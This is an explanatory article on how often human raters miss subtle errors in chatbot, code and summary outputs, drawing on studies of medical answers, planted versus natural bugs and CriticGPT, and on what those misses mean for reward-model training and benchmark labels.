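# Rater disagreement over subtle AI errors and its effect on training and evaluation

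## What is a subtle error, and how are human ratings used?

AI developers pay people, called raters, to judge what their systems produce. A rater may pick the better of two chatbot answers, mark false statements in a summary or look for bugs in code. Developers use these judgments to train later models, and researchers use them as answer keys for testing models and error-detecting software. Raters usually notice when an answer is off topic or stops making sense halfway through. They are much worse at noticing one wrong figure in a fluent and mostly correct paragraph, and they often disagree about whether such an error is there. An error they miss can enter the training data or the answer key as correct text.

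Take a model that has to summarise a news report about an outbreak of illness on a ship, and suppose that it answers:

> An illness affected 100 passengers and 5 crew. The operator has apologised to everyone on board and will

A hurried reader notices that the second sentence breaks off and marks the answer down. The first sentence looks fine, but it overcounts the sick passengers by five. In the news report, 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew. A quick glance back at the source may not reveal the error, since the numbers 100 and 5 both appear there. The broken ending was invented for illustration, but the miscount is a real example from *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a paper on finding unsupported statements in text that models write from supplied documents. The original raters had not marked it as an error.

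A conspicuous error, such as the broken ending, a refusal or a garbled table, is visible on an ordinary reading. The extra five passengers are a subtle error, which a reader can find only by checking the content.

This definition depends on how a reader finds the error and doesn't specify what kind of mistake it is. *RAGTruth* (2024), the collection of human-labelled model outputs that contains the miscount, defines subtlety differently. It counts a contradiction of the source as "evident" if it is easy to verify without much context, and gives incorrect numbers as an example. A "subtle" conflict replaces one term with another that has different implications or severity. The passenger miscount would probably be "evident" under this scheme, but the raters still missed it.

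### Two routes for a rating

On the first route, developers use ratings to train a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual process. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers written by people. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score well, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. At this stage the scores come from the reward model instead of the raters, and people may never read the answers being scored. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the raters'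 choices.

A single comparison carries very little information. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public data set of human preferences, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and suggests checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, and the reward model receives only that choice. The rater may have known that Zuma had left office, or may just have liked the longer, more careful reply.

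The ship summary shows how raters can end up choosing a response that contains an error. If the alternative is a complete summary with the same miscount, the rater will rightly pick the complete one, even though it contains the miscount. If the alternative has the right count but clumsier sentences, a rater who does not open the news report may well prefer the summary with the wrong count.

The second route leads to a test set. Raters mark answers, or single sentences, as correct or faulty, and researchers treat these marks as the truth when they score a system. These reference labels can show how often a chatbot errs, or how well a detector (a program that looks for errors in other models' text) finds errors. If the raters accept the sentence about the hundred passengers, its reference label is "no error", and a detector that correctly flags the sentence loses points.

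### What AI judges and automatic checks have replaced

By 2026 human raters supply only part of these judgments. Some now come from AI judges, which are language models that compare or score other models' answers. An early and influential version was Constitutional AI, from 2022. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a model first criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI evaluator, instead of a human rater, picks the better answer in each pair. Later studies suggest that such feedback can match human feedback on summarising and dialogue at a much lower cost. Many benchmarks now also rely partly or wholly on AI judges.

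The other substitute is an automatic check. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), an overview of eight years of language models, lists unit tests for code, proof checkers for mathematics and task-completion signals for agents among the rewards that laboratories train on. A proof checker rejects a proof with one false step, however well written it is. Software tests are weaker because they cover only what somebody thought to test. The overview also reports a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. The study found that human maintainers would reject a growing share of these changes because they are of poor quality, break something else or miss the point of the issue.

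AI judges depend on human labels too. A judge stands in for human judgment, so its developers need human judgments to test it and often to train it. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, trains a judge that scores each answer separately against a list of criteria generated by another model. Training rewards the judge when its scores put two answers in the same order as the preference data. If the raters behind that data preferred the summary with the miscount, training rewards the judge for preferring it too.

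The large laboratories still employ raters. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes paid workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a somewhat older model, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Neither document gives the share of training and evaluation that relies on raters. One reason to keep using them is that an automatic check needs an output that a program can verify, and much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether a cough needs a doctor, can't be checked that way.

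### Natural errors, planted errors and errors already caught

To find out what raters miss, a researcher needs text that contains errors, and the source of those errors matters. A natural error is one that a model made while doing its task. A planted error is one that a person or program put into an output on purpose, so that the researcher knows where it is. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of tests for detecting false statements by language models, adds a class between the two: real model errors that researchers provoke, for instance by withholding text the model needed to answer. Nobody chooses the individual errors in such a set, but the mix of errors will differ from that of ordinary use.

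Errors that somebody has already caught are also not a fair sample of natural errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of programming answers, used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. The researchers asked them to make sure that a critic, an AI model that points out possible faults to help a rater, missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably more subtle. The second set came from the ordinary rating of ChatGPT's answers and consisted of programming tasks on which a rater had given a low score and named a clear fault.

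The bugs in the second set are natural, but the set includes only bugs that a person had already noticed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that such bugs are typically easier for people to spot. A second rater's success in finding them is therefore weak evidence that the rater would catch the natural errors that the first rater overlooked.

An error's severity is separate from its subtlety. A misplaced heading is obvious but harmless, and a wrong dose may do great harm even though it is hard to notice in a well-written paragraph. In the OpenAI study, the planted bugs were harder to find than the caught ones and more severe on average.

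Medical answers give a better idea of how serious an overlooked error can be. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of them, the prompt told the model to include a factual error, so the set contains both natural and planted errors. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers rated the answers section by section, and GPT-5 then rated the same sections as an AI judge. Most of the sections on which these verdicts conflicted, and a few other doubtful ones, went to adjudicators, who decide an item after seeing that earlier judgments of it conflict. Some adjudicators were physicians and others were professional fact-checkers. The physicians found a major error in 35% of their initial judgments and a minor one in another 30%. At least one rater or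 the AI judge had missed something in each of these sections, so some of the errors that readers miss are serious.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose that a rater reads 100 sections of chatbot text, and that 20 of them contain an error.

| | Section has an error | Section is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Rater passes it | 16 | 79 | 95 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

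Recall is the share of real errors that the rater flags, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain an error, here 4 of 5, or 80%. The other flagged section had no error, so it is a false alarm. This rater gave the right verdict on 83 of 100 sections, only 3 more than a rater who flagged nothing would have.

The counts are made up but plausible. Cecil and Freedman scored their individual raters against labels that included the physicians' decisions and found a precision of 87% and a recall of 21%.

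Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires checking the flags. Recall requires the total number of errors, the 20 at the bottom of the first column, and nobody can be certain of that total when the errors are natural. In the medical study, a natural error that every rater and the AI judge missed never reached an adjudicator, so it was counted as correct text. The true recall may therefore be lower than 21%. Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever planted them knows how many there are, but raters may not miss them at the same rate as natural ones.

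### Why two raters disagree

Two raters may disagree about the same text because one missed an error, because one has a fact wrong, or because they apply different standards. Cecil and Freedman draw much the same distinction, and the records of their study contain examples of all three.

A parent asked about a teenager's greasy stools after fatty meals. One section of the chatbot's answer stated that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can lead to poor absorption and greasy stools. A physician who adjudicated the section initially found nothing wrong with it. After reading the AI judge's comment that colitis affects only the colon and does not typically have this effect, the physician changed the verdict to a major error. "I was initially wrong", the physician wrote, explaining that colitis sits too far down the gut to interfere with absorption. The physician knew enough to explain the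 error but had missed it in a sentence that was correct about Crohn's disease.

Another question was whether Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue and dizziness. The chatbot answered that it can. A rater objected that the disease is not known to cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. A fact-checker searched the websites of major clinics, did not find the symptom and classified the claim as a fabrication. A physician considered the symptom a possible complication for some people. All three had considered the claim, and they disagreed about whether it was medically correct.

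Matching labels can also conceal this kind of dispute. In an answer about a girl with cystic fibrosis, the chatbot put the calorie needs of such patients at 200 to 300% of the standard. The fact-checker found a hospital document that put them at 30 to 50% more than other teenagers need, and concluded that the chatbot had overstated the figure. The physician thought that many of these children do need two to three times the usual intake. Both marked the section as a major error because it had other faults, including a nutrition product for diabetics that the chatbot had presented as specific to cystic fibrosis.

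The third cause appeared in ratings of an answer about a child with worsening lung function, where the rater judged completeness and the adjudicators judged accuracy. The chatbot advised the parent not to change any dose without a doctor. The rater complained that it had not mentioned antibiotics and ventilation. Both adjudicators accepted that the section contained no factual error, though the physician added that the rater's points would still be worth including.

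These causes call for different remedies. A second look may settle the first and a reliable source the second, but further checking will not reconcile two people who are answering different questions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reserves the word "error" for cases in which raters do not follow their instructions. It separates these from ambiguity, where the instructions do not determine the answer, and from subjectivity, where the answer depends on the rater's own values or assumptions. For both, it recommends better instructions or a better set of labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) draws a similar distinction statistically, separating what a rater believes the right label to be from how reliably the rater expresses that belief. This second scheme does not suit the spotted-fever dispute, because a rater with a mistaken belief about a disease may express it with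 perfect consistency, which makes the mistake indistinguishable from a legitimate difference of opinion.

How common each cause is depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the items and rating error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. But taste can affect which answer a rater prefers, while it has no bearing on a fact such as the number of sick passengers on a ship. Cecil and Freedman give no such breakdown for factual errors because their study design does not separate slips, such as a wrong click or a tired reading, from considered differences of view.

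Researchers can use disagreement between raters to find items worth checking. But when all the raters of an item overlook the same error (a shared miss), their labels agree and nothing marks the item as doubtful. In the medical study, 389 sections that no human rater had flagged reached the adjudicators only because the AI judge had objected to them.

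## How many errors do human raters miss?

The most detailed measurement comes from Cecil and Freedman's medical study, in which an individual rater caught only about one error in five. Estimates for other kinds of text range from about a quarter of the errors to nearly all of them. Much of that variation comes from what researchers asked raters to read and how they defined an error.

### The medical chatbot answers

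Twenty people did the first round of rating: six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical professionals. They scored each whole answer for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 3, then went through it section by section. The researchers split the answers at line breaks, so a section was usually a paragraph or list item. Raters could mark a section as wrong about the facts or about how certain, risky or urgent something was, and any of these marks counted as an error. They did not have to verify references.

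For 1,741 sections read by at least two raters, all the raters agreed that the text made a factual claim. They disagreed about whether 402 of these sections contained an error. They were unanimous about the other 1,339, and everyone saw an error in only 6 of those.

GPT-5, acting as the AI judge, then read these sections and another 420 that had only one rater. The researchers told it in the prompt that factual errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one, but it still reported errors in 389 sections that no rater had flagged. The researchers added the 402 disputed sections and 43 others, for a pool of 834. Most of those 43 came from answers in which they had asked a chatbot to insert an error but neither the raters nor the judge had found one.

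At least one physician and one fact-checker examined every section in the pool. The 21 physicians, general practitioners hired through the recruitment site Prolific, answered from what they already knew, while the 156 fact-checkers had to look for a reliable source. Both groups gave a first verdict on each section before reading the raters' or the judge's objections. In the end, the physicians found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

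Cecil and Freedman then built reference labels from the adjudicators' decisions on the contested sections and the raters' unanimous labels on the rest. They left out sections on which two adjudicators of the same kind disagreed.

| Who is scored | Reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | Physicians' decisions added | 87% | 21% |
| Individual raters | Fact-checkers' decisions added | 75% | 20% |
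| AI judge | Physicians' decisions added | 90% | 71% |
| AI judge | Fact-checkers' decisions added | 90% | 80% |
| AI judge | Raters' unanimous labels only | 2% | 83% |

The last row scores the judge against the raters' unanimous labels, without adjudication. The judge found five of the six errors that the raters unanimously marked. It also flagged roughly two or three hundred sections that every rater had passed, all of which count as false alarms under these labels. A developer who had only these labels would have concluded that the judge was useless. However, the adjudicators upheld most of its flags, which is why its precision is 90% in the rows above.

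The raters' accuracy scores for whole answers were a poor guide to the errors in those answers. The correlation between an answer's average score and its share of faulty sections was −0.39, so the share of faulty sections accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores. Most of the longer answers with a perfect average score contained at least one faulty section, and in several of them more than half the sections were faulty. For very short answers in which every section had an error, the most common score was "fully accurate". Raters who compare two answers to train a reward model also give only an overall judgment.

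### How far to trust the one-in-five figure

The adjudicators learned from the first question that some reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt, and reading the comments then led them to change many of their verdicts. Physicians reported an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the comments and in about 85% afterwards. Some of these changes were corrections, such as the physician's change of mind about colitis and greasy stools. In other cases, adjudicators may have deferred to a persuasive but wrong comment, a risk that Cecil and Freedman acknowledge.

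As a rough calculation, if every error a physician accepted only after reading the comments was spurious, and the raters had flagged none of them, recall would rise from 21% to about 27%. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because physicians could go back and change their first verdict, so the 65% may already include some influence from the comments.

The adjudicators also counted more kinds of problems as errors. Raters did not have to check references or report missing information, but of the 692 sections in which physicians found an error, 21% had a comment about a citation and 22% had one about missing information. Many of these sections had other errors too. If all of them were excluded, recall on the remaining sections would still be below 40%, even assuming that raters had caught none of the excluded ones.

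The judge helped choose the pool, which affects its own score more than the raters'. Adjudicators checked the errors it found, but errors that only another detector would have noticed remained labeled as sound text. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran the judge nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these outputs had helped select the pool. Against the physicians' labels, median recall was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini, still about three times the raters' recall, and precision was a little above 80%.

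The adjudicators also disagreed with each other. Two physicians who judged the same section agreed 81% of the time, two fact-checkers 67%, and a physician and a fact-checker 73%. The label of any single section is therefore fairly unreliable. The recall figure is steadier, since it hardly changes whether physicians or fact-checkers decide, even though physicians worked from clinical knowledge and fact-checkers from published sources. Precision varies more between the two groups. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the raters' comments may have influenced physicians more, or that physicians recognised finer points that a search would not find.

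Nobody adjudicated a random sample of the uncontested sections, so the number of errors that both the raters and the judge missed is unknown. The exact figure of 21% depends on choices that another team might have made differently, but no single correction above would raise recall to 50%.

### The MedExpert recheck

Cecil and Freedman also tried the method on MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and the mental health of young adults. Another team had collected the labels from expert raters, who marked the sentences that contained errors. Usually one expert read each answer. Cecil and Freedman selected 124 sections on which their GPT-5 judge and the MedExpert labels conflicted, and gave them to physicians.

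In 65 of these sections, the judge had found an error where the labels showed none. The physicians upheld 51 (78%) of these findings. One of the missed errors was a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus. That claim might have harmed a patient who believed it. Others were trivial, such as a remark about whether the procedure involves stirrups. MedExpert's raters were looking for errors that could cause clinical harm, so they may have noticed some of the trivial ones and chosen not to label them.

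In the other 59 sections, an expert had marked an error and the judge had not. Physicians upheld the expert's label in 32 of them, so the original labels seem to contain false alarms as well as misses, although the difference in definitions makes this less certain too. The recheck covered only sections where the expert and the judge disagreed, so it can't be used to estimate recall for MedExpert as a whole. But it makes it unlikely that only Cecil and Freedman's raters had low recall.

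### Messages, summaries, translations and legal filings

Researchers can avoid disputes over what counts as an error by planting the errors themselves. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That is close to the figure for the chatbot answers, although the method was quite different.

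The numbers are higher for news summaries. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined two established test sets, QAGS-C and SummEval, in which three experts had compared each machine-written summary with its article. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same summaries. Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval.

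The adjudicators sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models reported an error that was missing from the original labels. They also sided with the models in 27 of the 40 cases where both models found no error in a summary that was originally labeled faulty. If the uncontested labels are correct, these decisions imply that the original labels had a recall of about 88% on QAGS-C and about 64% on SummEval. The SummEval figure also assumes that the remaining conflicts resemble the first hundred.

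These estimates are for three experts together. In SummEval, a summary counted as flagged if any of the three gave it less than full marks for consistency, and about a third of the faulty summaries were still not flagged, so a single expert must have missed more. On the other hand, the adjudicators could see the models' explanations and had no special training for the task, so they may have accepted some objections too easily. The texts were short, averaging 49 words in one set and 63 in the other, and the raters had the article in front of them.

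Answers appear to be harder to judge when the source material is longer. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 raters fluent in English judged sentences in answers that models had written from long documents. After two rounds of training, an individual rater was right about 77% of the time. When two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time. These figures measure accuracy, which can be high even when raters miss a large share of the errors.

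RAGTruth, the source of the miscounted ship passengers, has also been labeled a second time. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, the second pass marked at least one error in 676 answers where the original raters marked none. That count alone shows only that the second pass was stricter.

The available comparison in translation had no adjudicators, unlike the medical study. For *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), the author checked 500 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and found errors in 190. A panel of AI models caught 185 of these but also flagged 102 translations that the author considered valid. The author concludes that the panel was too ready to report minor errors. That may be right, especially since the line between a valid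 variation and a minor error is partly a matter of taste. But one person's labels can't show how many errors that person missed, and the same kind of comparison made the medical judge look far worse than it was.

Court filings contain many missed errors, but they can't be used to calculate recall, the share of errors that people catch. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations that the lawyer or litigant hadn't caught before submitting them. Some of those people may never have checked, and nobody knows how many fabrications others removed before filing. OpenAI's recheck of ChatGPT training answers, some of them code, found errors in answers that raters had called flawless, but it has the same limitation.

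*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in legal work, contrasts a fabricated citation with a draft's failure to mention a controlling precedent. A reviewer can look up the fabricated citation, but nothing in the text points to the missing precedent, so the reviewer can find it only by doing the research again.

AI judges also miss errors, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues made flawed copies of clinical notes and measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, where chance would be 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the change added or altered a fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it removed one. In Biro's experiment, by contrast, physicians caught omissions about as often as wrong statements. Studies that use an AI judge to find what raters missed will therefore tend to undercount omissions.

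### Experts and crowdworkers

In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical professionals did worst of the three groups of raters on medical text, despite their training. Measured against the physicians' decisions, recall was 37% for the AI researchers, 22% for the students and 12% for the medical professionals. The medical professionals' precision was also slightly lower, at 80% compared with about 90% for the others. The three groups ranked in the same order when measured against the fact-checkers' decisions.

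Different instructions are the most likely explanation. Students and AI researchers had to find at least one relevant source for each answer, while professionals could rely on memory. A doctor who reads a familiar-sounding paragraph may see no reason to look anything up. The comparison is weak, though, because the groups rated different selections of sections and each had only six or eight members. It also gives little evidence of how the professionals would have done with a source in front of them.

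Many of the flags that crowdworkers raise are wrong. For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test to mark the exact words that were wrong in short texts. Language models had written these texts from weather forecasts, phone specifications and football data. The researchers later checked 108 of the marks. They judged 49 correct and 31 incorrect, and in another 17 the crowdworker had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category. The rest were partly correct or impossible to decide.

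In the same study, the researchers checked a sample of marks made by AI models and compared the correct ones with human raters' marks. The overlap was only 51%, which suggests that people left about half of the affected text unmarked. It fell to 24% when the error category had to match too. The sample also included a task in which experts had marked propaganda techniques in news articles, so these figures do not describe crowdworkers alone.

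*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports a similar result for two people who marked errors in the same summaries. In the comparison where they agreed most, one made 176 marks and the other 154, yet each person's marks covered less than 40% of the other's. Overlap can be this low because each person misses errors the other finds, or because each flags things that are not errors. The check by Kasner and colleagues suggests that both happen.

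None of these studies scores experts and crowdworkers on the same texts, so they can't isolate the effect of expertise. The physicians had all the training they needed but caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors in patient messages, so knowing a subject evidently doesn't ensure that a reader will check every sentence.

### Where raters do well

The best human results come from *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), a study designed to make errors findable. It collected natural errors from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements, identifying which parts of a claim the supplied evidence supported, and deciding whether a factual question could be answered or rested on a false premise.

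Expert raters caught between 82% and 100% of the errors, depending on the task and the model, and almost never raised a false alarm. The AI error detectors available at the time did far worse, and some missed most of the errors. GPT-4 caught fewer than one in eight of its own errors on two of the tasks.

The conditions were favourable for finding errors. Most answers were under 170 tokens, or roughly 130 words. The researchers had avoided long documents and specialist knowledge, and had removed the few cases where the verdict seemed subjective. Between 62% and 81% of the answers contained an error, so raters had good reason to expect one. Cecil and Freedman, by contrast, told their raters that many or most sections would be accurate. The original labels took about six minutes per answer to collect, while Kasner's crowdworkers spent a little over two minutes on a text of similar length.

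Kamoi and colleagues tested their experts on 35 answers for each combination of task and model, and scored them against reference labels that one trained rater had written and another had verified. Any error that both of those raters missed counted as correct text, so the recall figures could be somewhat too high. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 82% and 21%, because the answers were short and easy to check.

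Human checking can also work in ordinary practice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, which alerts the reader to the error. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

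On some subjects, people also notice errors that AI judges miss. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh read stories, ideas and advice that models had written for their countries. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character sat in a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. No AI judge in the main tests caught more than 48% of the errors the native speakers found, so the judge's large lead in the medical study does not carry over to every subject.

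The native speakers also missed many errors. Two speakers and two AI judges marked each text independently, and the speakers then reviewed the marks. An error stayed in the set only if every speaker who reviewed it agreed. The speakers' own marks averaged 2.26 errors per text, while the finished set has about seven per text. A large share of the errors must therefore have come from the AI judges, and the speakers accepted them only after the judges had marked them.

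## Are a model's own errors harder to catch than planted ones?

The physicians caught a quarter to a third of the errors planted in messages to patients, while the experts caught nearly all the errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had made themselves in short answers. Recall is easier to calculate when the errors are planted, but recall on planted errors is a poor guide to ordinary rating unless a model's own errors are about as hard to find.

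The two most direct comparisons have opposite results. In OpenAI's 2024 study of bugs in ChatGPT's code, people had more trouble with the planted bugs. In a 2026 test on circuit designs, AI reviewers missed three times as many natural bugs as planted ones. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers obtained each set of bugs.

### Planted and caught bugs in ChatGPT's code

McAleese and colleagues needed code with known bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. They started from questions and answers in ChatGPT's training data and kept the answers that were at least half Python code. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers then planted bugs in some of the code, and also reviewed code as raters.

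One example in the paper is a function that should return a list of *n* separate empty lists. The correct version creates a new list each time. The contractor replaces it with a shorter expression that repeats one empty list *n* times. Both versions print the same thing, but in the second, adding an item to any list adds it to all of them.

A bug that ChatGPT produced by itself looks much the same. In a question taken from an earlier study of insecure code, ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir_old". Each of these bugs is in a single line, and a casual test would miss it. A reader could not tell from the code which one a person had planted.

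McAleese and colleagues asked raters to critique code containing either planted bugs or natural bugs that a rater had already caught. Each critique was a list of comments on the code's faults. The raters reported a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. Other raters, who could see a description of the known bug, then scored the critiques. They judged the human critiques comprehensive, meaning that no clear and severe problem was missing, more often for the caught bugs than for the planted ones. They also rated the planted bugs as more severe.

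This is an indirect measure of difficulty, because a critique can find the known bug and still lose marks for missing another one. For the planted bugs, though, raters scored whether a critique mentioned the known bug. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing fewer comments, then to gaps in people's knowledge of particular Python libraries, and third to the difficulty of the bugs.

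### Why caught bugs are easier

A made-up example shows how much it can matter that somebody had already noticed every bug in the caught set.

Suppose that ChatGPT's code contains 100 natural bugs. Any rater has an 80% chance of noticing each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of noticing each of 50 hard ones. The first rater will find about 40 easy bugs and 5 hard ones, a recall of 45%. If a researcher gives those 45 bugs to a second rater, that rater will find about 72% of them, because 40 of the 45 are easy. Of the 55 bugs that the first rater missed, the second rater would find only about 23%.

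More generally, measuring recall on bugs that a rater has already caught overstates it whenever some bugs are harder to notice than others. Let *p* be the chance that a rater notices a particular bug, and assume that two raters work independently. The second rater's expected recall on the bugs that the first one caught is the mean of *p*² divided by the mean of *p*. This equals the true recall, which is the mean of *p*, plus the variance of *p* divided by the true recall.

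The planted bugs were selected in the opposite way. Contractors were supposed to check that a critic model had missed each one at least once, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule. The study therefore compared natural bugs that a person had noticed with planted bugs that a model had mostly missed. The difference between the two sets is real, but it does not show that planting a bug makes it harder to find.

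Some natural bugs are missing from both sets. A bug could enter the caught set only if a rater had pointed out a clear issue, and a contractor had to be able to explain each planted one. In its announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledges that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer and that this work covered only errors that a critic can point to in one place. OpenAI also explains there that an earlier rater had caught the "naturally occurring" bugs. The paper's abstract doesn't mention this, so someone who reads only the abstract could think the results on natural bugs also apply to bugs that raters overlook.

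### Agreement about critiques

McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two raters preferred the same critique when they compared two critiques of the same code. They did this for three groups of code:

| Code under review | Who made the bug | Did raters see a description of a known bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code | ChatGPT | No |
| Code with a caught bug | ChatGPT | Yes |
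| Code with a planted bug | A contractor | Yes |

Agreement was low for the ordinary code and much better for the code with planted bugs. Raters had descriptions of only the planted bugs, so the gap does not by itself show that people find it harder to agree about a model's own errors. A description helps a great deal because the rater can check whether each critique mentions the bug. Without one, the rater has to review the code before judging anyone else's review.

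The caught bugs only partly separate these two explanations. They came from ChatGPT, like the bugs in the ordinary code, but raters saw a description of them. McAleese and colleagues report that raters agreed more when they had a description, which suggests that the description matters. But the caught bugs had been selected for having a good description, so they were probably clearer than the average bug in ordinary code. The study did not include a group of planted bugs without descriptions, which would have helped separate the explanations.

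McAleese and colleagues also found that, on planted bugs, raters agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the described bug than about whether it was comprehensive, or whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The critiques came from the same planted-bug data for every question, so the source of the bugs cannot explain this difference. They suggest that the question about the described bug is more objective.

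These figures all concern the quality of critiques, so they do not show how often two raters agree that a piece of code has a bug.

### Training critics on planted bugs

Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did far worse on both planted and caught bugs, though GPT-4 did the scoring instead of human raters.

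This result has possible explanations other than planted bugs being a good substitute for natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' lower agreement on unaltered code produced a worse reward model, which gave the critic worse guidance. Many unaltered answers also contain no severe bug, so a critic has less to learn from them. Leaving out the planted bugs also removed most of the training examples, which may have hurt the critic's performance.

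Training on planted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that the contractors had seldom planted. The planted bugs still helped it with natural ones, since it had better precision and recall on the caught bugs than a version of ChatGPT with similar training.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) reported a similar problem in news summaries. Detectors trained on artificial errors scored very well on new examples made the same way, and kept improving as training went on, but their scores on real model errors labeled by people rose and fell erratically. Belikova and Rykov warn that in current tests for false statements by language models, a good score on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones, because a detector can learn traces of how the artificial errors were made.

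These results show that planted and natural errors differ in kind. They leave open which are harder for a person to notice.

### Errors in "flawless" answers

The caught set leaves out natural errors that the first rater overlooked, but McAleese and colleagues did look for some of these. They ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code, although CriticGPT had been trained on code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially.

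In a separate test, a second rater judged "flawless" answers without critiques and gave a similarly poor rating to only 6%. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers without that filter, so the two figures don't show that critiques helped people find four times as many errors.

McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of the "flawless" answers the critic flagged, so the 6% and 24% rates do not show which method finds more errors. Out of 1,000 such answers, second raters working without critiques would mark down 60, or 6%. If the critic flagged 250 of the same answers and reviewers marked down 24% of those, they would also mark down 60. If it flagged 500, they would mark down 120.

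The reviewers in the first test also had an advantage, because the critique showed them where to look. Some may have accepted a false complaint, since OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about a problem the critic invented. A fairer test would use only flagged answers and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers.

Even so, the critic turned up hundreds of natural errors in answers that a rater had passed as perfect.

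### Critic help and contest problems

CriticGPT improved people's reviews of the caught bugs. Raters preferred a critique by a person working with CriticGPT to one by an unaided person in 60% of comparisons. The announcement's claim that people with help "outperform those without help 60% of the time" refers to this preference, not to a 60% rise in bugs found. CriticGPT alone did about as well, winning 63% of comparisons with unaided people, but it invented more problems than people working with it did.

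On the planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The larger margin may mean that people struggled more with planted bugs, but CriticGPT had also been trained mostly on such bugs.

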